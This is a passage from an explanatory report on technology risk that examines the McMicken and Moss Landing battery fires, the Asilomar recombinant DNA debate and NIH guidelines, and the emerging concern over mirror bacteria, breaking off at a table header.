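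LG Chem disputed the first factor but accepted that the clean agent could not stop the runaway, that gas had built up and that the plan was inadequate. It also complained that DNV GL had not examined the two and a quarter hours between the first crew's arrival and the explosion. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, covered those hours in a separate report on the firefighters' injuries, and LG Chem endorsed that report's recommendations for managing such emergencies. LG Chem said it had advised Fluence, which maintained the battery, to keep the door shut until it could be opened safely, though LG Chem had a strong interest in showing that its advice was good.

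John Zahurancik, Fluence's chief operating officer, said in Greentech Media's *The Arizona Battery Explosion Is Changing Conventional Wisdom on Safety* that things had largely worked as intended and "we still had an event". An event tree for an ordinary fire would have counted the discharge of the suppression system as a success and ended there, but at McMicken the explosion came after the discharge.

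*Grid-scale Energy Storage Hazard Analysis & Design Objectives for System Safety* (Rosewater, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) used systems-theoretic process analysis, a method intended to catch accidents of this kind. Researchers at two American national laboratories prepared the study for APS. In this method, analysts first define the losses to prevent. They then map everyone and everything that controls the system, from the battery's software to the fire crew, and ask when each control action would be unsafe, even if no component has failed. Opening a door, for example, is sensible after an ordinary fire has gone out but dangerous if the room is full of flammable gas.

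Rosewater and colleagues found six ways a loss could arise: one each in procurement, design, firefighting and recovery after an incident, and two in the automatic controls. They proposed ventilation to keep gas below explosive levels, protection in case it exploded anyway, barriers to stop thermal runaway from spreading between cells or modules, and displays to give firefighters critical information. They acknowledged that batteries then on the market might not meet all these objectives, and that meeting them might cost too much.

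### What started the runaway

DNV GL traced the fire to lithium metal that had built up inside a cell until it caused a short circuit. Investigators had found deposits containing lithium in similar cells, and DNV GL interpreted a drop in voltage as the first sign of the failure.

Exponent thought that an electrical arc outside the cells was more likely than a short circuit inside one, for several reasons. Deposits from similar cells did not conduct electricity when Exponent tested them, so they could not have caused a short circuit. The rack's insulation monitor had recorded fluctuations before the voltage dropped. The rack also went from charging to discharging at 4.9 amps, which suggested that current was escaping through two breaks in the insulation. Copper inside the cells had melted in places, mostly near the edges and next to melted metal outside, whereas a short circuit inside a cell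 usually causes more localised damage.

Exponent also forced pairs of the same model of cell into thermal runaway, and their voltage did not recover afterwards. At McMicken, however, the voltage of the whole rack fell from 799.9 to 796.1 volts and then rose to 798.9 for about half a minute.

These are serious objections to DNV GL's explanation, but they do not establish the alternative. Some of the deposits reacted with air as lithium metal does, and one ignited, though Exponent suggested that they contained lithium within a material that did not conduct. The battery logged readings only every two seconds, too slowly to capture an arc. Arcing had damaged rack 15 in many places, but Exponent conceded that the marks did not show where the event had begun, and it had not yet tested a whole rack.

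Exponent called its opinion preliminary. LG Chem went further in its covering letter, saying that DNV GL's theory "can be ruled out", but it also said that nobody had identified the root cause with reasonable scientific certainty. The second statement fits the evidence better. LG Chem had an obvious interest in the answer, since a short circuit inside a cell would implicate its product. An arc caused by damp or corrosion might implicate the container, its air conditioning or the way others had installed the equipment, though LG Chem had also supplied some of the electrical equipment in the rack.

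Either proposed cause would have heated the cells, and in either case the gas would have had no way to escape. Which one was responsible therefore matters less for explaining the explosion than one might expect from the dispute over it.

### Who knew about the gas

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) summarised the accident, with APS's cooperation, in *Battery Energy Storage System Cascading Thermal Runaway* (2021). The summary states that the contributing factors and their possible effects "were not well known" when the battery was commissioned, so its design did not address them.

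LG Chem had already rejected this view for the gas. The battery was installed around September 2017, and LG Chem and Exponent cited several earlier signs that people understood the danger:

| Year | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers show that the products of incomplete combustion in thermal runaway are flammable |
| 2012 | DNV GL comes to regard the explosion risk of gas from individual cells as a "known-known", by its own later account |
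| 2014 | Published experiments measure the composition of the gas and the pressure when a simulated mixture explodes |
| November 2015 | A workshop hosted by the New York fire department discusses how to ventilate the gas safely |

The workshop is the strongest evidence, because nearly 100 people from the industry took part and it concerned batteries in buildings. According to its written materials, combustible and toxic gases "need to be ventilated safely", and designers should consider how ventilation might interact with fire suppression. That concern was close to the problem at McMicken, because a fan that removes explosive gas may also remove the suppression agent.

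The date DNV GL gives is almost as awkward for APS, because it means APS's investigator knew about the gas from individual cells five years before the battery was installed. But knowing that a cell gives off flammable gas is not the same as foreseeing that a successful discharge of fire suppressant could leave a container at risk of exploding. The 2015 materials raised the interaction as something to consider but did not work through the accident. On this evidence, McMicken belongs with Toulouse and Buncefield, among the accidents whose pathways specialists knew about but assessors left out.

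Both sides had reasons to describe this history as they did. If the gas hazard was unknown, it is harder to blame APS and the companies that designed the system for failing to guard against it. If it was well known, they should have installed ventilation and written a better emergency plan. LG Chem, which made the battery modules, argued that the gas hazard was widely known and noted that other companies had designed the container. But it said nobody had known that Novec 1230 could not stop runaway from spreading between modules, and that its modules met the safety standards of the time, which did not require designers to prevent that spread. These claims may all be true, but LG Chem called a hazard unknown only where its own product was involved.

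### New tests and a new code

UL 9540, a safety standard for storage systems, had existed since 2016. A companion test method, UL 9540A, measures what happens when a cell goes into thermal runaway. Testers begin with a single cell and can work up to a complete installation.

| Level | What the test examines |
|---|---|
| Cell | How runaway behaves, and what gas comes out and how flammable it is |
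| Module | Whether runaway spreads between cells, and how fast heat and gas emerge |
| Unit | Whether fire spreads between modules, and whether gas explodes or fire restarts |
| Installation | Whether the fire protection works, and what danger of explosion or renewed fire remains |

Engineers can use the results of the cell test to design ventilation, and the larger tests show whether one bad cell can destroy everything around it. When McMicken was built, testers did not routinely check how fire would spread through a large system.

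The National Fire Protection Association, whose codes many American authorities adopt, issued the first edition of NFPA 855, its standard for installing storage systems, soon after the McMicken explosion. It took effect on 25 August 2019, and its subjects include explosion control, detection, spacing and emergency planning. It also calls for a hazard mitigation analysis, which uses UL 9540A results. Work on the standard must have begun before the explosion, so the accident cannot have prompted it.

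According to WECC, the first edition lacked a scope because utilities wanted an exemption. The 2023 edition, which took effect in September 2022, added one to ensure that it covered utilities. A draft of the 2026 edition would let owners stack enclosures if a large-scale test showed that fire would not spread beyond the stack. The test method, UL 9540A, has also changed, and UL, which sells the testing, offers it under both the fifth and sixth editions. Two new batteries built at about the same time may therefore be tested under different editions.

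Design changed along with the rules. Most new plants use separate outdoor containers, so that a fire should destroy only one of them. Manufacturers are also moving from nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cells to lithium iron phosphate, which stays stable up to about 230°C instead of 160°C and burns less fiercely. Iron phosphate cells mostly emit smoke and unburned gas. This helps to prevent a fire from spreading, but unburned gas exploded at McMicken, so these cells still need ventilation or another form of explosion control.

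Some of the advice is out of date. WECC reproduces a list of industry recommendations for old batteries that includes considering clean agents, although WECC itself describes how one failed to stop the thermal runaway at McMicken. A clean agent may still be useful against an ordinary electrical fire, provided the owner deals with the gas separately.

### What a 99 per cent fall means

UL's *Battery Energy Storage System Incidents and Safety* (2021) described the use of grid batteries as largely safe and successful, despite incidents around the world. The best-known evidence for this comes from the *BESS Failure Incident Database*, kept by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that utilities largely fund. The database records fires, explosions and other failures that increased safety risks at commercial and utility-scale batteries. EPRI reports that the failure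 rate fell by 99 per cent from 2018 to 2025.

The rate compares failures with the total capacity installed up to that point:

failure rate = failures in a year ÷ cumulative installed capacity

Growth in capacity would not by itself reduce the failure rate per unit of capacity, because if new batteries failed as often as old ones, failures would rise in proportion to capacity. A 99 per cent fall in the rate is therefore good evidence that the average unit of capacity now fails far less often. But if capacity grew a hundredfold over the same period, the number of failures each year would stay the same.

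The average also gives little information about old batteries. In the invented example below, capacity grows from 1 to 100 gigawatt-hours, and the rate falls by 99 per cent in two ways.

| | First year | Later, if all batteries improve | Later, if only new ones are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of old batteries (GWh) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity of new batteries (GWh) | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Failures a year in old batteries | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
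| Failures a year in new batteries | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Failures per GWh | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last column, people living near an old battery are in as much danger as before. EPRI would have to publish separate rates for batteries of different ages and designs to show which column is closer to the truth.

When failures are measured against capacity, the rate can also fall because companies build fewer but bigger plants, even if each plant is as likely as before to have a fire. Fires at bigger plants may be much worse. The McMicken battery held about 2 megawatt-hours, and the part of the Moss Landing plant in California that burned in 2025 held 1,200, yet each counts as one failure.

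EPRI attributes the improvement to lessons from early failures, which is plausible given the changes in design and testing. The failure rate cannot show how much each change contributed, or how much of the fall is due to the new batteries being new. EPRI also worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the analytics company TWAICE to sort failures by cause, such as design, manufacturing, construction or operation. They had to rely on public reports, private conversations and expert judgement, because companies often do not publish their investigations. EPRI notes that New York State encouraged manufacturers to disclose the root causes of failures but did not require this in its proposed fire code.

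Outsiders also cannot fully check the rate, because the graph includes 33 incidents that EPRI knows about but leaves out of its public database. Repeating the calculation from the database alone will give different results. Including these incidents is better than ignoring them, since they are real failures. Early ones make the fall in the rate steeper, while recent ones make it shallower.

EPRI acknowledges that it misses some incidents, particularly from before 2018 and 2019, when the industry began paying more attention to safety. It may also miss more recent ones that only local media covered. These gaps would have to be very uneven between years to overturn the general result. EPRI would have to have missed nine out of ten failures in 2025 and none in 2018 for the true fall to be 90 per cent instead of 99.

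### Moss Landing and the older plants

Vistra, an American power company, built the first part of its Moss Landing battery in the turbine hall of an old power station. This part contained 4,539 racks of LG's NMC cells, stacked two high on each of two floors, and was then the largest grid battery in the world.

WECC says in its summary that the plant was constructed before NFPA 855 was released. Its own dates show otherwise.

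| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Vistra announces the battery |
| April 2019 | McMicken explodes |
| August 2019 | The first edition of NFPA 855 takes effect |
| December 2019 | Construction begins at Moss Landing |
| July 2020 | DNV GL and Underwriters Laboratories report on McMicken |
| End of 2020 | The Moss Landing battery starts operating |
| January 2025 | The battery burns down |

The design was complete and accepted before the code appeared, but construction had not begun. A plant can therefore count as older for the purposes of safety rules before anyone has started to build it. Changing the design at that stage would have taken time and money, but much less than rebuilding the plant after it opened.

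To guard against runaway, Vistra's plant had a system, which McMicken lacked, to spray water into individual battery modules. Smoke detection first let water into the pipes for one zone, and then heat had to open a nozzle in the affected module. Requiring both steps protects expensive equipment from accidental soaking, but a failure of either one keeps the water out. If each step failed once in 100 times, for example, the system would fail about twice in 100.

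On 16 January 2025 Vistra began a capacity test at 11:00, which involved charging the batteries fully. A fire alarm sounded at 14:48, and firefighters arrived 18 minutes later. At 16:48, as conditions grew worse, they had the exhaust fans turned on to clear the smoke and the overhead sprinklers, which were ineffective against the fire, shut off. About an hour later, flames began to break through the roof. The authorities evacuated the surrounding area, closed part of Highway 1 and told people farther away to stay indoors. WECC reports that air monitoring found no significant risk to public health. The building and all its batteries were a total loss, and the ruins burned again for about ten hours in February.

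The racks had undergone UL 9540A testing, but that was clearly not enough to show that a fire in a hall with thousands of them would stay small. The newest part of Moss Landing has 122 outdoor containers that together hold 1,400 megawatt-hours, or about 11 each. A fire confined to one container would destroy less than a hundredth as much storage as the fire in the hall.

The timing of the fire suggests that the capacity test may have played a part, but does not prove it. WECC also cites a study of 23 battery fires in South Korea, 18 of which happened when the batteries were more than 95 per cent charged. This is a reasonable cause for concern because a full battery has more energy to release. But if those batteries were nearly full 78 per cent of the time, about 18 such fires would be expected by chance. The figure supports caution during capacity tests, when many plants reach their highest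 charge, more than it supports a precise estimate of the risk.

Without rebuilding, owners of old plants can charge the batteries less, install better gas and smoke detectors, add explosion protection and train with the local fire department. WECC recommends reviewing each plant's operating limits with the manufacturer. Charging less reduces the electricity available for sale, but it can also make the batteries last longer. Spacing is much harder to change, because moving tightly packed racks apart might require a second building. The advice to upgrade applies only "to the extent possible", so an owner can follow it without removing the most dangerous feature.

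WECC's recommendations to battery owners are voluntary, whereas the American nuclear regulator told the owners of older reactors to check their plants urgently after the doubts about emergency cooling in 1966. Battery owners also have little detail to work from. Vistra and other companies gave WECC some information in confidence, and several owners of batteries that had caught fire asked for anonymity. In December 2025, eleven months after the Moss Landing fire, separate teams were still investigating its cause. About 27 gigawatts of grid batteries were in place across western North America at the time.

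## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from different species. They had to consider that a tiny release might grow into a large one, because a living organism can multiply after it escapes. Battery fires and gas pipeline leaks, by contrast, stop when the fuel or gas runs out.

The usual method starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its main set of genes. Researchers cut the loop open with an enzyme, insert a piece of foreign DNA and put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece whenever it divides. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the insert usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA. The bacterium was normally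 *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the standard laboratory species, which also lives in the human gut.

The feared accident had several steps, and nobody had good data on any of them. Foreign genes would first have to make a bacterium dangerous. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, people worried about genes for resisting antibiotics, making toxins or causing cancer. A laboratory worker might then swallow the bacterium or carry it outside. It would have to survive in the gut, or pass its plasmid to bacteria that could, and then spread to other people.

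### Pollack's telephone call

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli* so that she could grow copies of the viral genes and study how they worked. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and biologists did not know whether it could do the same in people. In June she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where Robert Pollack was teaching. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Pollack wanted the experiment stopped at once and contacted Berg to say so.

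In the DNA Learning Center's recorded interview *Outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*, Berg remembers Pollack asking him whether he realised how dangerous it would be to put cancer genes into a bacterium from the human intestine. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Pollack feared "a real disaster" if one of the viruses then in use turned out to cause human cancer.

Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. They proposed that scientists ask whether such an experiment needed to be done at all, and give up some of their freedom to follow their curiosity. They never sent it, because they feared that James Watson, the laboratory's director, would retaliate, according to Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

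Berg dismissed the objection at first, but discussed it with colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later. That summer he lectured at a school for young scientists in Erice, Sicily, where about eighty people stayed up until midnight debating genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the controversy. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) cites an account in which the students wanted to discuss ethics and Berg would have preferred health hazards.

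It probably helped that the objection came from outside Berg's laboratory. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained the worry away if it had affected his own work, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. Berg, Watson and the biochemist Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's.

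In January 1973 Berg and others held a meeting on the risks of tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg said that failing to study the hazards seriously would be "to play Russian roulette". Francis Black of Yale replied, in effect, that precautions also cause deaths by delaying cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths from the research might be justified by the lives it saved.

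Around the same time, Berg had the members of the Stanford laboratory tested for antibodies to SV40. Yi reports that all of them had been exposed to the virus. No one had fallen ill, but the result showed that a microbe could easily spread from the bench to the people working there.

### The moratorium of 1974

Mertz also decided against the experiment, but in 1972 she and Ronald Davis found a much easier way to join DNA, which meant that many more laboratories could do such work. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer announced that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance and grown the result in *E. coli*. The scientists present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and a smaller majority voted to publish the letter. Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the conference, asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem.

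The Academy responded slowly. Baltimore (2022), in *Session I Keynote*, recalls that Berg telephoned a few people and formed a committee, which the Academy then made official. During their work, the committee members learned that Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had grown frog genes in bacteria, which suggested that genes from almost any organism might grow there too.

In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would add genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or similar carriers. The committee asked only for caution with other animal DNA. It also called for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical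 research.

This moratorium was an interim measure with no legal force, and some scientists thought it unnecessary, but Grace found that everyone observed it. The committee had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The scientists who paused also had much less to lose than a utility with a half-built reactor.

### Asilomar, February 1975

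About 150 people from 15 countries, plus journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They had little evidence to go on, and the organisers doubted that the participants would agree. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what scientists and their institutions might owe if someone were harmed. Grace reports that the talk frightened many listeners and made them more willing to accept restrictions the next day.

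The organisers had planned to issue the recommendations as their own statement, but participants insisted on a vote and approved them overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak, so the vote may overstate how much participants agreed.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", so they recommended that protection be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more. They described four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

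| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria |
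| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | Giving a very virulent human pathogen resistance to a useful antibiotic |

Berg's abandoned experiment would have counted as moderate risk. The statement ruled out some work for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

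### Strong rooms and weak bacteria

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after Asilomar, and in mid-1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were compulsory for institutions it funded. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 meant an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards through the whole room, and in a P4 laboratory, scientists handled everything through gloves attached to airtight cabinets.

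The guidelines also required a level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The first level, EK1, was *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients scarce in nature, or by making it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut. They had to send data to the NIH showing how poorly the weakened strains survived.

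Even a very weak strain can leave survivors if there are enough bacteria. A dense culture contains about a billion cells per millilitre. If one cell in 100 million could survive outside, then

10 millilitres: 10¹⁰ cells × 10⁻⁸ = 100 survivors

10 litres: 10¹³ cells × 10⁻⁸ = 100,000 survivors

These survival figures are only an illustration, but they show why Berg and colleagues wanted stricter containment for large cultures.

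The physical and biological barriers fail for different reasons. A torn glove or a broken fan does not help a bacterium survive in sunlight. This matched what some reactor regulators had asked for in 1966, separate defences of different kinds. However, scientists could use a less secure room if they had a weaker strain, so the single mistake of overestimating the strain's weakness could compromise both barriers. Grace reports that the weakened bacteria were less crippled than their designers had believed.

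Containment also helps much more with some accidents than with others. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and new procedures halving that rate. The procedures would halve the harm if each escape caused a few stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape could devastate the world. The guidelines handled this problem mainly by forbidding the experiments that seemed most dangerous, so safety depended on someone recognising the dangerous experiments in advance.

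### Testing the hazard

Berg and colleagues had asked for research on how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA would help them survive there. They noted that the molecular biologists who made recombinant DNA did not usually study these questions and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

Some of those specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. According to Talbot, they agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to settle in the gut, compete with the microbes already there, harm its host and reach new people. K-12 survived poorly in people, and one added gene was very unlikely to supply everything it lacked. The conclusion applied only to K-12, and it left open whether a harmless bacterium might deliver a dangerous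 piece of DNA to the cells of someone who swallowed it.

Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested that possibility in mice and published the results in *Science* in 1979. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, as SV40 does in hamsters. A very small amount of polyoma can infect a mouse, so even a rare transfer of viral DNA from bacteria to mouse cells should have been noticeable. The researchers put the complete viral DNA into a plasmid and the plasmid into weakened K-12. They then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them, and found no signs of polyoma infection. The purified plasmid did not infect mice either.

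An experiment like this can reveal a lot with few animals, because each one receives so many bacteria. Suppose that 30 mice each receive a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. If each bacterium acts independently, the chance that any one of them causes an infection is, with 95 per cent confidence, below

3 ÷ (30 × 10⁹) = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion. The numbers are invented, but they show an advantage over reactor safety, where the same rule would require thousands of years of operation to confirm a much less demanding target.

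The team also put polyoma DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. When the phage carried two copies of the DNA joined end to end, injecting it did infect mice, though much less readily than polyoma itself. Two critics, Rosenberg and Simon, argued in *Nature* that the experiments had not shown the work to be safe. Their objection was reasonable, because the outcome depended on how the DNA was arranged and the researchers could not test every arrangement. But polyoma itself was more dangerous to mice than any of the recombinant forms, so putting its DNA into bacteria seemed to reduce the danger of infection, at least for this virus.

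The historian Susan Wright objected to how scientists had chosen the tests. Grist quotes from a transcript Wright used, in which one participant said that using known pathogens made more sense scientifically but was the wrong direction politically. Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". These remarks are good evidence that some scientists wanted a reassuring result. A test with a disease-causing bacterium would have been harder to pass, and would have shown more about what might happen if the foreign DNA reached such a bacterium.

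Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that no major journal published the results. This account does not match the mouse experiments published in *Science*, in which the bacteria caused no infections. Related experiments did produce tumours in hamsters injected with purified recombinant DNA, which may explain the tumour claim.

### How the NIH relaxed its rules

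The NIH began revising the guidelines in 1977 and issued a new version in December 1978, after public hearings and 170 written responses to its final draft. The new version lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. The NIH also added outsiders to the advisory committee, which had begun with 14 scientists and now had 25 voting members. At least six members had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or public health.

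Anyone could now propose a change. The NIH published each proposal for comment, and the committee discussed it in public before voting. By August 1982 the NIH had published 13 further sets of changes, about one every three months. These changes exempted more experiments, lowered containment requirements again and reduced the need for prior approval.

Some scientists thought the rules were being relaxed too fast. In 1979, after the committee voted for a broad exemption for *E. coli* K-12, one critic complained that important questions from Falmouth remained unanswered. The critic cited the polyoma results and work by Stuart Levy on the survival of supposedly disabled strains.

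Talbot, writing as an NIH official in 1983, reported that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. This was strong evidence about the experiments scientists had done, but much weaker evidence about those they had put off or done only under strict containment. The NIH settled the issue gradually, by removing restrictions and watching for trouble, rather than by applying a single criterion like the limit on cladding temperature in a reactor.

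### Was the hazard ever there?

The simplest criticism of Asilomar is that scientists restricted useful research because of an imaginary danger. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), a fiftieth-anniversary editorial, calls the fears "greatly overstated" but describes the meeting as a remarkable success. Berg later noted that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so artificial combinations were less novel than they had seemed. The geneticist George Church added that biologists knew before Asilomar that changes to a microbe's genes easily weakened it.

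These points are stronger in hindsight, because biologists did not yet know how commonly genes move between species in nature. Grace also observes that someone can sensibly prepare for a disaster while expecting it not to happen, if it would be bad enough. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The moratorium held back little research, since it was short and covered few experiments. It is harder to defend every detail of the guidelines, which imposed expensive precautions for years on work that proved harmless. But improved laboratory safety was valuable, because many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes, and the blood tests at Stanford had shown how easily workers could be exposed.

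### Was it a model of self-restraint?

Admirers emphasise that scientists raised the alarm about their own work and stopped it voluntarily. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes one scientist who praised their "self denial and social responsibility". Self-interest also played a part, as many participants wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders. They largely succeeded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

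The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The field was small, its leaders supported the pause, and most researchers depended on NIH money. Commercial competition was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Companies later followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to Grace, but Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to copy the insulin gene. Pollack and Cobb count only one other such pause since, in 2012, when influenza researchers stopped some bird flu experiments.

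The moratorium also did not test whether scientists would give up a field permanently. Grace doubts they would have done so for a moderate risk without strong evidence, because many wanted to continue their research and some thought science should never be restricted. This doubt is relevant to mirror bacteria, because some scientists have proposed stopping work on them before anyone can make one.

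### What the organisers left out

At the opening session, David Baltimore ruled out discussion of biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering. He said that the new technique might be the most potent yet for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with the question. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left this out. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop such weapons.

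A stronger statement probably would not have stopped that programme. The Soviet Union had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development of biological weapons and came into force a month later. The omission mattered more because it left the description of the risk incomplete. A reader of the Asilomar statement could conclude that containment was the main problem, although safety cabinets cannot prevent a deliberate release.

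Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda by arguing that scientists could settle technical questions but were unlikely to agree about ethics in four days. They were probably right about the meeting, but their argument does not explain why those who attended should have decided alone what risks the public would bear. The organisers invited few experts in public health or the environment, and no member of Science for the People, an activist group that opposed the research, attended. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, reports that after Asilomar the American debate turned to accidental releases, regulation and who should decide.

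In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a citizen review board. The members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules of this kind helped the biotechnology industry around Boston, now the world's densest cluster of such companies.

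## Mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but no rotation makes one match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units.

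A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works by small changes and would have to reverse every molecule at once. With suitable food, a mirror bacterium should live and divide like its ordinary counterpart, so the danger would come from how it interacts with other organisms.

The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 were making decisions about experiments they could already do, but mirror bacteria are probably 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) by RAND, an American research organisation.

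### Why natural defences might fail

Molecules in the body recognise each other largely by shape, so a receptor that fits a left-handed molecule may not fit its mirror image. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that bind to typical bacterial molecules. Almost all the molecules these receptors are known to detect are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). If the receptors cannot bind to the mirror versions, the immune system may not respond properly. The body's enzymes also have trouble cutting mirror proteins, and immune cells need to cut up an invader's proteins to display the pieces, which helps start antibody production.

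Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would instead stay and multiply. Most pathogens have special means of overcoming a particular host's defences, but mirror bacteria might not need any, so a single kind could infect people, animals and plants.

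In soil and water, phages and single-celled predators called protists limit bacterial populations. A phage makes a bacterium copy the phage's genes, which a mirror bacterium could not read. A protist might swallow a mirror bacterium but probably could not digest it, as The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness.

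### From a research goal to a warning

The hazard was documented long before anyone acted on it. In 1992, after a laboratory made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026).

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They were drawn to mirror bacteria, which might reveal something about the origin of life and produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, remembers that everybody "thought this was cool" and that no immunologist was in the room (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

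That year the foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) quotes the grants' aim, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

Meanwhile Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned with catastrophic risks, began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt came to suspect that an escaped mirror organism might be unstoppable. In February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could dismiss the concern.

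By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding, became convinced of the danger and was embarrassed not to have raised it herself. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first thought the body could make antibodies against any shape, mirrored or not. He changed his mind after considering the steps that come before the body makes antibodies. Glass said he felt ill when he realised that his two decades of work might contribute to a catastrophe.

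On 12 December 2024 the group released a 299-page technical report alongside the *Science* article, which had 38 authors from ten countries. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. A few specialists already knew of this hazard, as a few had known of the hazard behind the Toulouse explosion. Others missed it partly because the chemists making mirror molecules, the biologists building cells and the immunologists knew little of one another's work.

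### What experiments can show without a mirror bacterium

The predictions in the report rest on evidence of uneven strength.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
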